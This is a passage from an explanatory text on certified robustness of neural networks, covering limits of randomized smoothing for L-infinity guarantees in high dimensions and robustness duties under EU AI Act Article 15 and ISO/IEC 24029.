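Three papers show that using other kinds of noise can't remove the problem. *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that guarantees L-infinity robustness for every possible network must grow in proportion to √*d* on nearly all pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest L-infinity budget the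 method can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) derives the same rate for methods that use only how often each answer occurs under noise.

A network may be more robust than these results allow the method to prove. Methods that use more information about the network, such as its weights, may also be able to prove more.

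Dimension may matter less than these rates imply because larger images can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, as Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2019. Suppose someone enlarges a 32-pixel-wide photograph to 224 pixels by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block. A network that averages each block reduces the noise to a seventh, so it can handle σ = 3.5 as well as the original network handled 0.5. The radius grows from 1 to 7, but the guarantee per value stays at 4.6/255.

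The argument holds exactly for copied pixels. In real photographs, averaging removes fine detail along with the noise, so it helps less when a task depends on that detail.

### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup systems.

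The article requires developers to address threats such as adversarial examples and tampering with training data, where relevant. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. A lender has this problem when its own decisions determine the data for its next model. But the article sets no failure rate, perturbation budget or number of tests.

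According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU product-safety law.

ISO/IEC 24029, a series of international standards on the robustness of neural networks, covers methods in more detail. Part 1, *Assessment of the Robustness of Neural Networks – Overview* (2021), describes statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, *Methodology for the Use of Formal Methods* (2023), explains how to state a robustness requirement over a set of inputs and prove that a network meets it. One such requirement is stability, meaning that the answer stays the same throughout the set. The developer still has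 to choose the set and justify why, for example, a proof for changes of 1/255 is enough for the intended use.
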